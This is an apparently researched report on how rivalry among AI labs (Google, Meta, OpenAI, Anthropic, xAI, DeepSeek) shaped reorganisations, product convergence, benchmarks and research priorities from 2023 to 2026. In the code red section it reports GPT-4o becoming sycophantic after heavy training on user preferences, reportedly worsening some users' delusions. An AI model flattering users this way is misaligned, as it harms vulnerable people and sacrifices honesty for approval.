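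In April 2023, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. DeepMind had made its name with programs that mastered Go and chess, and with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Kahn and colleagues, Hassabis then redoubled Google's work on large language models, the area where OpenAI was strongest. The first Gemini model appeared in December 2023, a little over a year after ChatGPT, and matched it on a series of benchmarks. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily work in 2019, also returned and did some of the technical work.

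Google's new products had embarrassing faults. In early 2024 Gemini's image generator produced Black Vikings and Black Nazis because of a clumsy attempt to avoid toxic pictures, and that spring Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat glue and rocks. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists did poorer work when racing rivals. The same may have happened at Google, since Pichai admits that its chatbot was not ready in 2022, but neither Goldman nor Kahn and colleagues show that haste caused these particular mistakes.

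Google might have merged its two AI labs even without ChatGPT. It had been reducing DeepMind's independence since buying the company in 2014, according to a Reuters investigation from August 2026, carried by The Indian Express as *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. Running two labs that both needed chips for very large models would also have been expensive. But Google had kept them apart for nine years and merged them within five months of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT probably determined the timing, and it very likely made language models the centre of the merged lab's work.

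In this case, Google shifted its research as well as its product work. It is harder to say what Google gave up, because neither Fortune article names a project that it postponed. DeepMind also continued its scientific work. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, though he and his colleagues had done that work before the merger.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 after developers found its Llama 4 models, released that April, weaker than its benchmark results had suggested. It then postponed the largest Llama 4 model. In June it paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of the month Mark Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which would include Meta's existing AI research lab,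 its AI product teams and a new group to build the next generation of models.

Llama 4 disappointed mainly by comparison with other labs' models, so the technical failure can't be separated from the pressure of competition. Meta tried to catch up by hiring its competitors' staff. Goldman writes that by December dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's new unit or for Thinking Machines, the company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

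Investor pressure and cost savings are weaker explanations for Meta's reorganisation, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the company's votes and the reorganisation raised spending. His own determination to catch up may explain more, since another chief executive with an equally profitable advertising business could have bought models from a different company.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its superintelligence unit, including some at its existing research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), but spared Wang's new model-building group. FAIR had more room for exploratory research than any other part of Meta, so the cuts are better evidence than Google's merger that catching up can take people from such work. But Meta said it wanted smaller teams that could decide faster, and a company without rivals might also cut a large research lab. More than a year after the reorganisation,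 Meta's best model still trailed the leaders.

### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a code red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) quotes people who knew of the memo as saying it called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, Wall Street Journal reporters saw the memo itself, so its contents are among the best documented in any of these cases.

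*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Journal article that appears in Low (2025), describes OpenAI as losing ground on several sides. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had drawn many new users since August. Kahn and colleagues add that Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in the autumn. Among business customers, the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's market share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. OpenAI disputes those figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

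#### What Altman moved up and put off

| Moved up | Put off |
|---|---|
| Better use of feedback from users | Advertising |
| Personalisation | AI agents for health and for shopping |
| Speed and reliability | Pulse, a personal assistant |
| A wider range of questions that ChatGPT can answer | The Sora video generator, for eight weeks |

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI would delay the other projects and not scrap them.

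OpenAI's first priority was user feedback, which is partly research. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers and asked which was better, and OpenAI trained its models on the choices. Altman linked the method to LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors the same kind of question. Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI there, and Altman said that OpenAI should be at the top.

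OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on user choices in 2024, and usage rose sharply. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make a model unsafe. By spring 2025 GPT-4o had become so eager to agree with people that families and users accused it of worsening delusions, and some of them sued. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training to avoid giving user feedback too much weight.

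Altman's first priority was a quick way to make ChatGPT more popular, with few known benefits for the hard reasoning that OpenAI's researchers cared about most. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall's model likewise predicts a shift towards quick projects as a race tightens. One memo fits that prediction but is far from a test of it. OpenAI also kept working on a slower project, the new reasoning model that Altman promised for the following week.

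#### Other explanations for the order

Competition explains the memo better than cost-cutting does. Altman postponed advertising and shopping projects, which Kahn and colleagues note were among those OpenAI was relying on to break even by 2030. A company chiefly worried about its next set of accounts would have sped them up. But ads might have annoyed people enough to send them to other chatbots, a risk that MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) raises.

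OpenAI was losing money, and an Associated Press report in Newsday put its commitments to cloud and chip companies at more than $1 trillion. Losing users would have made it harder to raise the money to meet those commitments, so gains by Google would also have worried OpenAI's investors and lenders.

OpenAI may also have had a technical problem. Kahn and colleagues report rumours that several of its large pre-training runs in 2025 had not produced better models. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection. Google credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to it. If the rumours are true, OpenAI would have had to address the problem whatever Google did, but Gemini 3 made it urgent by showing that pre-training could still produce better models.

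OpenAI's push for ChatGPT also began before Gemini 3. In October 2025, executives had declared a milder "code orange" and told staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Product head Fidji Simo and finance chief Sarah Friar had been asking for more resources for ChatGPT, while many researchers wanted to work on more advanced systems. Gemini 3 may have settled the argument in Simo and Friar's favor. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the two aims did not conflict, because the company plans to spread the benefits of AGI through wide use of its products.

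Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap publicly defended the order a week later. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*, he calls it "a way of forcing company focus" and an ordinary business practice, and says it was refreshing for a company "doing a bazillion things". The timing suggests that Gemini 3 prompted the order, though sprawl may have been part of the reason. OpenAI had grown to 3,200 employees and had been sprawling for a good while, but Altman acted in the two weeks after Gemini 3's release.

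#### What came of it

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead from Google. The code red does not explain this, because OpenAI had probably finished the model before Altman wrote the memo. Simo told Fortune (2025) that the model had been in the works for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. She said the code red helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. The Journal's unnamed sources say that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. If so, competition may have made GPT-5.2 less polished, but it was not why OpenAI built it.

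The threat may also have been smaller than it looked. On the day of the release, Altman said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than he had feared, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Windows Central reported that he expected to end the code red in January and said earlier ones had usually lasted six or eight weeks.

This code red lasted about three months. On 6 February OpenAI told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to a CNBC report cited by Business Today (2026). The order was still in force five days later, when Heath (2026) published an interview, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, in which Simo hoped that a new model would end it. OpenAI lifted it after releasing GPT-5.4 in early March, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends 'code red' focus on ChatGPT*, which cites Heath's unnamed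 sources. It is unclear whether the order caused ChatGPT's recovery, because OpenAI also released a new chat model and a new image generator in those months, and it would probably have released something anyway.

Simo told Heath that the code red affected the ChatGPT teams and the researchers who worked on products, but not the long-term research groups that reported to Altman. This is the clearest statement anyone has made about whether the code red shifted research, though Simo ran the product side and had reason to reassure researchers whom rivals were trying to hire. She was also less clear about computing resources than about staff. Fortune reported that the code red directed both to ChatGPT, so the long-term groups could have lost compute even if none of their researchers changed teams.

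### OpenAI narrows its projects in 2026

Not all of the delayed projects returned after the code red ended. Advertising came back first. By February Simo was explaining how it would work, and in late March OpenAI was testing ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. Shopping came back in a smaller form, with OpenAI focusing on helping people browse products and no longer handling purchases itself. The fate of Pulse and the health agents is unclear.

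On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which Altman had earlier paused for eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the closure covered the app, the website and the service that let other companies use the model. OpenAI also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT. Three months earlier, Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let its characters appear in OpenAI's products.

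Simo had prepared staff for cuts that month. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*, Simo warned against "side quests" and said OpenAI needed to succeed with productivity tools, above all for businesses. She added that the company was acting as if it were under a code red, though she saw little point in declaring one for everything. OpenAI's priorities were now coding and business customers.

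In December, OpenAI's main threat was Google, and Altman asked for a more popular chatbot. By March it was Anthropic, whose Claude Code had become a favourite of software developers, and OpenAI shifted its emphasis to the market where Anthropic was strongest. OpenAI's priorities changed when its most worrying rival did, which a fixed plan doesn't easily explain. Still, Lightcap was talking about business customers on the day he defended the code red, so some of the change had begun earlier.

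| Explanation for closing Sora | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Anthropic was gaining with coding tools, and OpenAI moved towards them | Does not explain why Sora had to close completely |
| Cost | Sora used a lot of compute and made no profit | Many AI products lose money and stay open |
| Investors | OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing | No document shows that investors asked for it |
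| Legal risk | Users made unauthorised videos of public figures, and estates complained | OpenAI has kept other products that attract lawsuits |

Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) gives weight to all four reasons, mainly the planned listing and the price of compute. OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of people and computers. Cost and rivalry overlap because the cost of running Sora includes what the same chips could have earned in other uses. Once a competitor was making large sums from coding agents, OpenAI gave up more potential revenue by using chips for video, even if its electricity bill stayed the same.

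OpenAI spared at least one project that was far from making money. In March it was still developing a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive, which it had told a court would not ship before February 2027. Altman has long argued that new devices will change how people use AI, and he told journalists in December that OpenAI's real battle would be with Apple. OpenAI seems to have kept the project because of his conviction, rather than for revenue or to compete with Anthropic. That support may not have lasted, since 智东西 lists hardware among the projects that OpenAI downgraded or closed in 2026.

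That list also includes AI for science, which would mean that the narrowing reached exploratory research. There is less evidence for this than there is about Sora, because Simo's instructions concerned the products she ran and OpenAI's public announcements were about an app and a shopping feature. Axios does not say what happened to the researchers who built Sora, and a lab can close a product while its researchers apply what they learned elsewhere.

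### Google in 2026

Google fell behind again within months of Gemini 3. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees at a town hall to move faster. The Reuters investigation in The Indian Express attributes its account of the town hall to people who knew of his remarks, which Google declined to answer questions about. One source said Brin had been telling important staff for several months that they needed to catch up.

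The biggest gap was in coding. Reuters' sources say Google delayed its new flagship model by two months after internal tests showed it trailing rivals at coding. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) identifies the model as Gemini 3.5 Pro and gives June as the original target. Two of the sources blame earlier choices at Google, which gave fewer resources to coding and other areas that later proved critical because computing capacity was short and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed with one another. Four sources also said Google's bureaucracy made it slower to release models than its smaller rivals.

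Google's shortage of chips and quarrelling managers would have been problems even without a competitor, so it was not only responding to Anthropic. But it might have been satisfied with its model's coding if customers had not been able to buy a better one.

#### The reorganisation of 5 August

Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab from Hassabis on 5 August. Jeff Dean, another of Google's best-known AI leaders, said the same day that he was leaving to start a company. At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said several teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Reuters' sources describe these teams as nontechnical, so this move did not include research groups.

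In messages to staff, Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up and was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", while Hassabis presented the move as his own decision, which would give him time to think about AGI and its effects on society. Neither mentioned the late model. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that Google did not link the reorganisation to delays and that a spokesperson called Dean's departure a separate matter.

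Hassabis's account has some support. Two of Reuters' sources said he had reduced his role in managing Gemini soon after its launch in 2023, and five said Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Pichai had also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in 2025, to build Gemini into its products. The 5 August announcement therefore made official an arrangement that already largely existed, and was not a sudden response to Claude Mythos.

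But the gradual transfer of power may itself have been a response to competitors. Four sources said that some DeepMind leaders lost influence as Kavukcuoglu became central to Gemini, and one said Brin supported him. He also had a reputation inside Google for caring more about commercial uses. Leaders in the cloud division, which sells AI to businesses, expected his promotion to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce chips.

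Google also had a geographic reason to move AI leadership to California. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that the 2023 merger had left researchers on two continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated staff in both places. Kavukcuoglu had moved to California, and so had the head of an important coding project. Google had tolerated the separation for three years and acted when it was months late with a model, which suggests that competition affected the timing, though the company may also have simply found it better to have its leaders in one building.

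Investors probably wanted results, since Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. But they did not welcome the reorganisation. Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent that day according to Reuters, and about 5 percent according to Nolan. The fall is only slight evidence against the idea that Google reorganised to please the stock market, because Pichai could not have known how traders would react.

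Google's position improved in the autumn with Gemini 4 Argon, but that is poor evidence that the new structure worked. Hassabis said in his farewell message that Gemini 4 was already under way, so work on it had started before the reorganisation.

#### Research outside Gemini

Before August, Google DeepMind had pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, according to Reuters. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, argued that the real disagreement was over research priorities. He said Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about long-term directions such as world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict what will happen in an environment. Axios quoted Shipper as an outside commentator without inside knowledge. Reuters had also reported in 2025 that Hassabis resisted some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, though his allies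 at Google denied that he neglected the business.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that daily work at the lab would stay the same, but other parts of the Reuters account make that less certain. Employees under some of the leaders who left in August had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their teams. Some feared that commercial work would absorb them. These fears date from the week after an announcement and are not evidence that Google closed any project.

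One source did describe a change in research itself, saying that Brin, who holds no executive title, was using his influence as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people's help. OpenAI was already working towards an automated AI researcher, so this would have moved Google closer to a rival's plan.

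## Whether rival labs build the same things

If Brin steers Google's resources towards AI systems that improve themselves, Google will be pursuing much the same plan as OpenAI. Economic models predict this convergence when one project pays far better than the others, as in the example where both labs chose the coding agent. Comparing when real labs first released the same kind of product is a simple way to look for this convergence.

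The table below covers reasoning models and three kinds of agent. A research agent searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with links to its sources. A command-line coding agent runs in the text window where programmers type commands. A computer-use agent looks at a screen, moves the cursor, clicks and types. The table includes DeepSeek along with the five main labs because it was the second of the six to release a reasoning model.

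| Product | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Days from first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 Dec 2024 | None by 24 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 (Think), 19 Feb 2025 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 Nov 2024 | 69 |
| Research agent | Deep research, 2 Feb 2025 | Research, 15 Apr 2025 | Deep Research, 11 Dec 2024 | Not confirmed | DeepSearch, 19 Feb 2025 | Not confirmed | 53 |
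| Command-line coding agent | Codex CLI, 16 Apr 2025 | Claude Code, 24 Feb 2025 | Gemini CLI, 25 Jun 2025 | Muse Code, 5 Aug 2026 | Not confirmed | DeepSeek Harness, 13 Aug 2026 | 51 |
| Computer-use agent | Operator, 23 Jan 2025 | Computer use, 22 Oct 2024 | Project Mariner, 11 Dec 2024 (prototype) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 93 |

"Not confirmed" means the release date is uncertain, and the lab may well have such a product. Meta, for example, publishes its models' scores on a test of computer use. A few dates could be off by a day. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) is dated 19 February, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the model the day before. xAI describes its research agent as writing a report but does not mention citations.

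### What a short lag shows

The second lab followed the first within 51 to 93 days. Few teams could plan, train and test a reasoning model that fast, because the work needs a finished language model, a large stock of problems with checkable answers and long training runs. The second lab had almost certainly started work before the first lab's release. A command-line coding agent is an exception because much of it is ordinary software around a model the lab already has, so a small team might write one in seven weeks.

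A rival's release can still change when a lab shows its own work, and the labs often released products they admitted were unfinished. OpenAI called o1-preview an early version. xAI was still training Grok 3 when it announced the model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes computer use as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Haste is one explanation, but early releases also bring in feedback. Anthropic said it wanted feedback from developers on computer use, and it gave the same reason for releasing Claude Code as a research preview.

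The length of a lag also depends on what counts as a release. DeepSeek released its finished reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Google's *2024* (2025) calls Project Mariner an early prototype, and counting it as a release would instead shorten the computer-use lag from 93 days to 50.

A bigger problem is that these four rows include only products that several labs built, since a project that only one lab tried has no lag to measure. The table can show how quickly labs arrive at a shared project, but not what fraction of their projects they share.

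### Why labs might converge

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Copying a rival's product | Followers arrive after at least the time it takes to build the product, and they study the original |
| Shared scientific results | Several labs arrive at about the same time, including labs that have little contact with each other |
| Researchers changing employers | A lab catches up after hiring people who did the work elsewhere |
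| The same customers | Labs converge on what buyers pay for and differ more where their buyers differ |
| The same benchmarks | Labs converge on abilities that have a public test, and move on together when the test wears out |

Rival labs can build the same product for more than one reason. The best evidence of copying comes from coding agents. The Decoder's *Deepseek wants to take on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex* describes job advertisements in which DeepSeek sought heavy users of Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or GitHub Copilot to work on its own coding agent. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents, dates the resulting product to 13 August 2026, almost 18 months after Claude Code. DeepSeek therefore had plenty of time to study Claude Code and watch its sales.

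Even here DeepSeek had another reason, since it had already used the Harness internally to test its own models, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The Dark Horse Platform*. Meta's reason was similar. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying it trained its new model together with its coding agent, Muse Code, so that the model would perform at its best. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks that long sequences of tool use now matter more than anything else in a model, and that Meta built an agent partly to get them working. If he is right, a lab that never planned to sell a coding agent might still need to build one.

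A lab may also copy a product's name without copying the research behind it. Google released a research agent called Deep Research, OpenAI released "deep research" 53 days later, and xAI released DeepSearch 17 days after that. Google says it pioneered the category. But OpenAI built its agent on a version of o3, a reasoning model it had announced in December 2024, so much of the work must have come before Google's launch.

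The labs also want the same buyers. In February 2025, The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted to overtake OpenAI in selling models to developers and hoped for revenue of up to $34.5 billion in 2027, up from a projected $3.7 billion in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) explains that the company optimised its model somewhat less for maths and computer-science contests and more for the tasks businesses use models for. Its early testers included Cursor, Cognition and Replit, which sell coding tools. Anthropic could see from these companies that developers would pay for a coding agent, and its rivals could see the same companies growing.

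By November 2026, Amplifying was tracking 47 coding agents, 40 of them command-line tools. Far more companies make these agents than could have hired staff from Anthropic, so demand probably explains more of the crowding than staff moves do. Late entrants can still find users. DeepSeek claims 1.54 million daily users for the Harness, although nobody outside the company has audited the figure, which includes people using it for work other than coding.

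The evidence that staff moves lead labs to build the same things is thinner. Meta hired heavily from rival labs in 2025 and released Muse Code a little over a year later, which fits that explanation. But Meta also increased its spending and changed its leaders in those months, and a company can learn how a coding agent works by using one.

### Reasoning models as a test of copying

Reasoning models allow a better test, because the dates are close together and DeepSeek published how it built its own. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use a chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers. It also reported that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI gave few details of the method, but a rival could now be confident that an expensive approach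 would work.

DeepSeek (2024) released its preview 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on two sets of maths problems and reported that its scores on one of them rose as the model thought for longer. DeepSeek was plainly measuring itself against OpenAI, but that does not mean it took the method from OpenAI.

Copying o1 would have been difficult because a company could not simply collect the model's reasoning steps from the product and train on them. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reports that OpenAI showed users only a summary of its model's thinking, while DeepSeek displayed the whole process.

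DeepSeek had also started early, publishing a maths model and a reinforcement-learning method, group relative policy optimisation, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The method has a model attempt a problem several times and rewards the attempts that do better than the group's average. DeepSeek later used it to train R1. After R1 came out, Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had little to gain from saying so, which makes his statement better evidence than a similar claim from DeepSeek would be.

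OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Distillation could have improved R1's general knowledge or writing style even if DeepSeek developed the reasoning method itself, so the accusation and Chen's remark can both be true.

Google released its first reasoning model 98 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, xAI 160 days after and Anthropic 165 days after. When Anthropic's appeared, Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that Mistral's models and Meta's Llama were the only big model families still without one. If researchers had carried the method from lab to lab, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, should have been early, but it was fifth of the six companies. DeepSeek, which recruits mostly in China, was second. Shared science explains this order better than the movement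 of researchers does. Google researchers had published work on chains of thought in 2022, so every lab knew that models do better when they write out their steps.

Anthropic may have been late by choice. It wanted one model that could answer at once or think for longer, and it let developers limit the thinking. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had announced a similar plan for GPT-5, so the labs converged even on what Anthropic presented as a different philosophy.

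DeepSeek, at least, seems to have developed the reasoning method mostly in parallel with OpenAI. OpenAI's success is still the most likely reason that so many labs put the method into products within six months. Measuring OpenAI's influence on DeepSeek's agenda would require knowing how many researchers and chips DeepSeek moved to reasoning after September 2024, which DeepSeek has not published.

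### How a benchmark becomes a shared target

DeepSeek could claim to have matched OpenAI's o1-preview because both companies had used the same maths tests. A public benchmark gives every lab the same score to improve. Customers and journalists can compare labs' scores, and a research team can check its own after each experiment, which makes it easier to argue for more compute. That argument is harder to make for work on abilities that have no accepted test.

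SWE-bench Verified is one such target. A Princeton-led team created the original SWE-bench in 2023 from real bug reports in open-source software such as Django and scikit-learn. A model receives the code and a bug report and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI had programmers check the problems and published 500 that they judged fair as SWE-bench Verified.

| Date | What happened |
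|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes SWE-bench Verified |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 49.0 percent, up from 33.4 for the earlier version |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 63.7 percent, or 70.3 with several attempts at each problem |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.9 percent |
| February 2026 | OpenAI says the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well |
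| September 2026 | Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" |

In October 2024, Anthropic claimed a lead over OpenAI on a benchmark that OpenAI wrote, pointing out that its model had beaten o1-preview despite not being a reasoning model. A lab that ignores a benchmark therefore leaves its rivals free to advertise their results on it.

Some of these scores are not comparable. Anthropic could run only 489 of the 500 problems on its own systems, and both of its February 2025 figures are shares of those 489. Counting the other 11 as failures would lower 63.7 percent to about 62. For the higher figure, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke the software's existing tests and had another model pick the best of the rest. That method uses more compute per problem, so the gap between 63.7 and 70.3 percent reflects the extra compute as well as the model's ability.

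OpenAI's audit in February 2026 looked at 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct answers. Those 82 or so problems made up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a model that solved every fair problem would score about 84 percent, only a few points above the record of the previous November. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. By then, a one-point gain might have come from a better model or from a remembered answer.

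It is hard to say how much of the labs' work on coding came from SWE-bench and how much from customers. Anthropic said it was moving away from contest problems and towards business use, but its SWE-bench score still rose steeply because businesses pay for bug fixing. Maths contests are better evidence that tests influence labs, since few customers need a model that can sit an exam for American school pupils. xAI still tested Grok 3 on the 2025 edition of that exam within a week of the exam's release, and reported 93.3 percent at its highest-compute setting, which makes 64 attempts at each question.

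Labs also adopt each other's tests. NE Herald reports that Google released DeepSearchQA, a benchmark for research agents, and that Meta now publishes its DeepSearchQA scores beside results on newer coding and computer-use tests. Those tests include OSWorld 2.0, the successor to a benchmark on which Anthropic scored 14.9 percent in October 2024, when the next-best system scored 7.8 percent.

Labs are running out of hard question-and-answer tests too. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that the best models now score a little over 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a quiz across all subjects that its makers meant to be about as hard as a test of knowledge can be. The next step is to give models problems that nobody has solved. Mathematics suits this because a computer can check a formal proof, so a lab can reward a model for each proof that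 works. The Economist thinks that improving models is probably the main reason labs do science, and reports speculation that the maths papers OpenAI published this autumn were a by-product of training. If so, unsolved problems would become the next target that labs share.

### One general model or many specialised ones

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have approached science differently. Chen told The Economist that OpenAI is "bitter lesson-pilled", a reference to an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that large systems with simple designs beat systems built around researchers' own ideas about a task, in fields from chess to speech recognition. OpenAI has therefore bet that a model that can handle every task will also be the best at each one. Pachocki's preference for a very general system fits that bet.

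DeepMind's best-known scientific work, AlphaFold, is a specialised system that cannot hold a conversation or write software. The same is true of GenCast, which Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2024) presents as the state of the art in weather prediction. But in May 2026 DeepMind released its "co-scientist", which runs several copies of Gemini that propose, discuss and improve hypotheses. Many people saw this as a change of direction, while Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, called it an expansion.

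Kohli's description fits the record better. Google had announced an earlier version of the co-scientist in February 2025, well before its leaders changed, and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company, still develops specialised models descended from AlphaFold. DeepMind has added OpenAI's approach to its own. The balance between the two approaches could change now that the people in charge of Gemini also oversee DeepMind's research.

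It is still unclear how much general models gain from training on science. A preliminary study led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on questions about protein folding, and the model also improved at spatial, graph and general reasoning. This supports the idea that a general model can gain from work in one science, but it does not show that such a model could replace AlphaFold. The Economist raises the possibility that training on hard science makes models more uneven, so they excel in some fields and make laughable mistakes in others.

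Commercial interest also affects how attractive labs find the bitter lesson. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, trained a supernova detector on her laptop with 15,000 examples. Anyone with good data can compete with a lab at that kind of work, but very few companies can afford to train a frontier language model. A lab that has already bought enormous data centres has good reason to hope that general models win, and OpenAI has less to fall back on than Google if they don't.

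By 智东西's account, OpenAI cut back its AI-for-science projects in 2026, yet in the autumn it announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems and answers to more than 300 other open questions in mathematics. Relying on one general model may also explain how the company could produce such results despite the cuts.

### Pictures, video and open weights

Labs differ more in which media their models produce and in whether they publish a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a model whose weights are public. Entries marked 2025 describe releases from that year and may be out of date.

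| Lab | Image and video models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images; closed the Sora video app in 2026 | Two gpt-oss models (2025), but no current flagship |
| Anthropic | None known | None known |
| Google | Images, video and music | Gemma models, but not Gemini |
| Meta | Images and video (2025) | Llama models (2025) |
| xAI | Images and video (2025) | Older Grok models (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Image models (2025) | Its flagship models |

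Google has the widest range. It released a cheaper version of its Veo video model in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, and a new music model, Lyria 3.5, in September. Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so both have a use for video even if few people subscribe to a video app. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. One would expect this pattern if customers determine what labs build.

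The labs' policies on weights also follow their market positions. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of smaller models and charge for access to their best ones. DeepSeek, which has had to win developers from better-known American companies, published the weights of its V4 models in July and August 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. Its Harness is also free and works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

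### Whether the labs grew more alike in 2026

On balance, the differences between the labs shrank in 2026, mainly because of coding. Meta and DeepSeek released command-line agents within about a week of each other in August. Engadget's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* describes Meta's as a competitor to Claude Code and Codex. OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's market when it closed Sora, and DeepMind added a general system to its specialised ones. Several labs also want AI to do more of their own research, which is the aim of OpenAI's automated AI researcher.

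DeepSeek became more like its American rivals in business as well. Three days after releasing V4-Pro, it raised the peak price of text generated by its smaller V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens, according to AI Central. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has raised about 100 billion yuan ahead of a stock-market listing. The listing will soon give it shareholders to satisfy, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

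Google and OpenAI differ more in video than they did a year ago. Since Sora closed, Google is the only one of the three leading labs with a major video model. The labs may also differ more in exploratory research, which the evidence from products leaves out. Some of that research appears only in published papers.

Labs in the same market can still try different things. On 31 October DeepSeek released a prototype called Super-agent, which reads developers' group chats and suggests fixes before anyone asks. DeepSeek's user manual says the aim is to take up as little human attention as possible. Claude Code, by contrast, started in early 2025 as a tool that waited for a programmer's instructions.

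## How chief scientists set long-term goals

A lab starts the research behind a product a year or more before customers see it, so it is hard to tell from release dates why the lab chose that research. Two of the people who make these choices at OpenAI have explained them at length. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told OpenAI's podcast in 2025 that he decides which technical path the company will bet on and which long-term research to pursue. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, sets the research organisation's priorities with Pachocki, allocates compute and is accountable for carrying out the plan.

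### Ranking 300 projects

Chen says in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one or two months. The research organisation had about 500 people at the time, so many of the projects must be small experiments. The ranking guides who gets chips, and researchers try to get round it with what Chen calls backroom deals. He finds it hardest to tell a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now.

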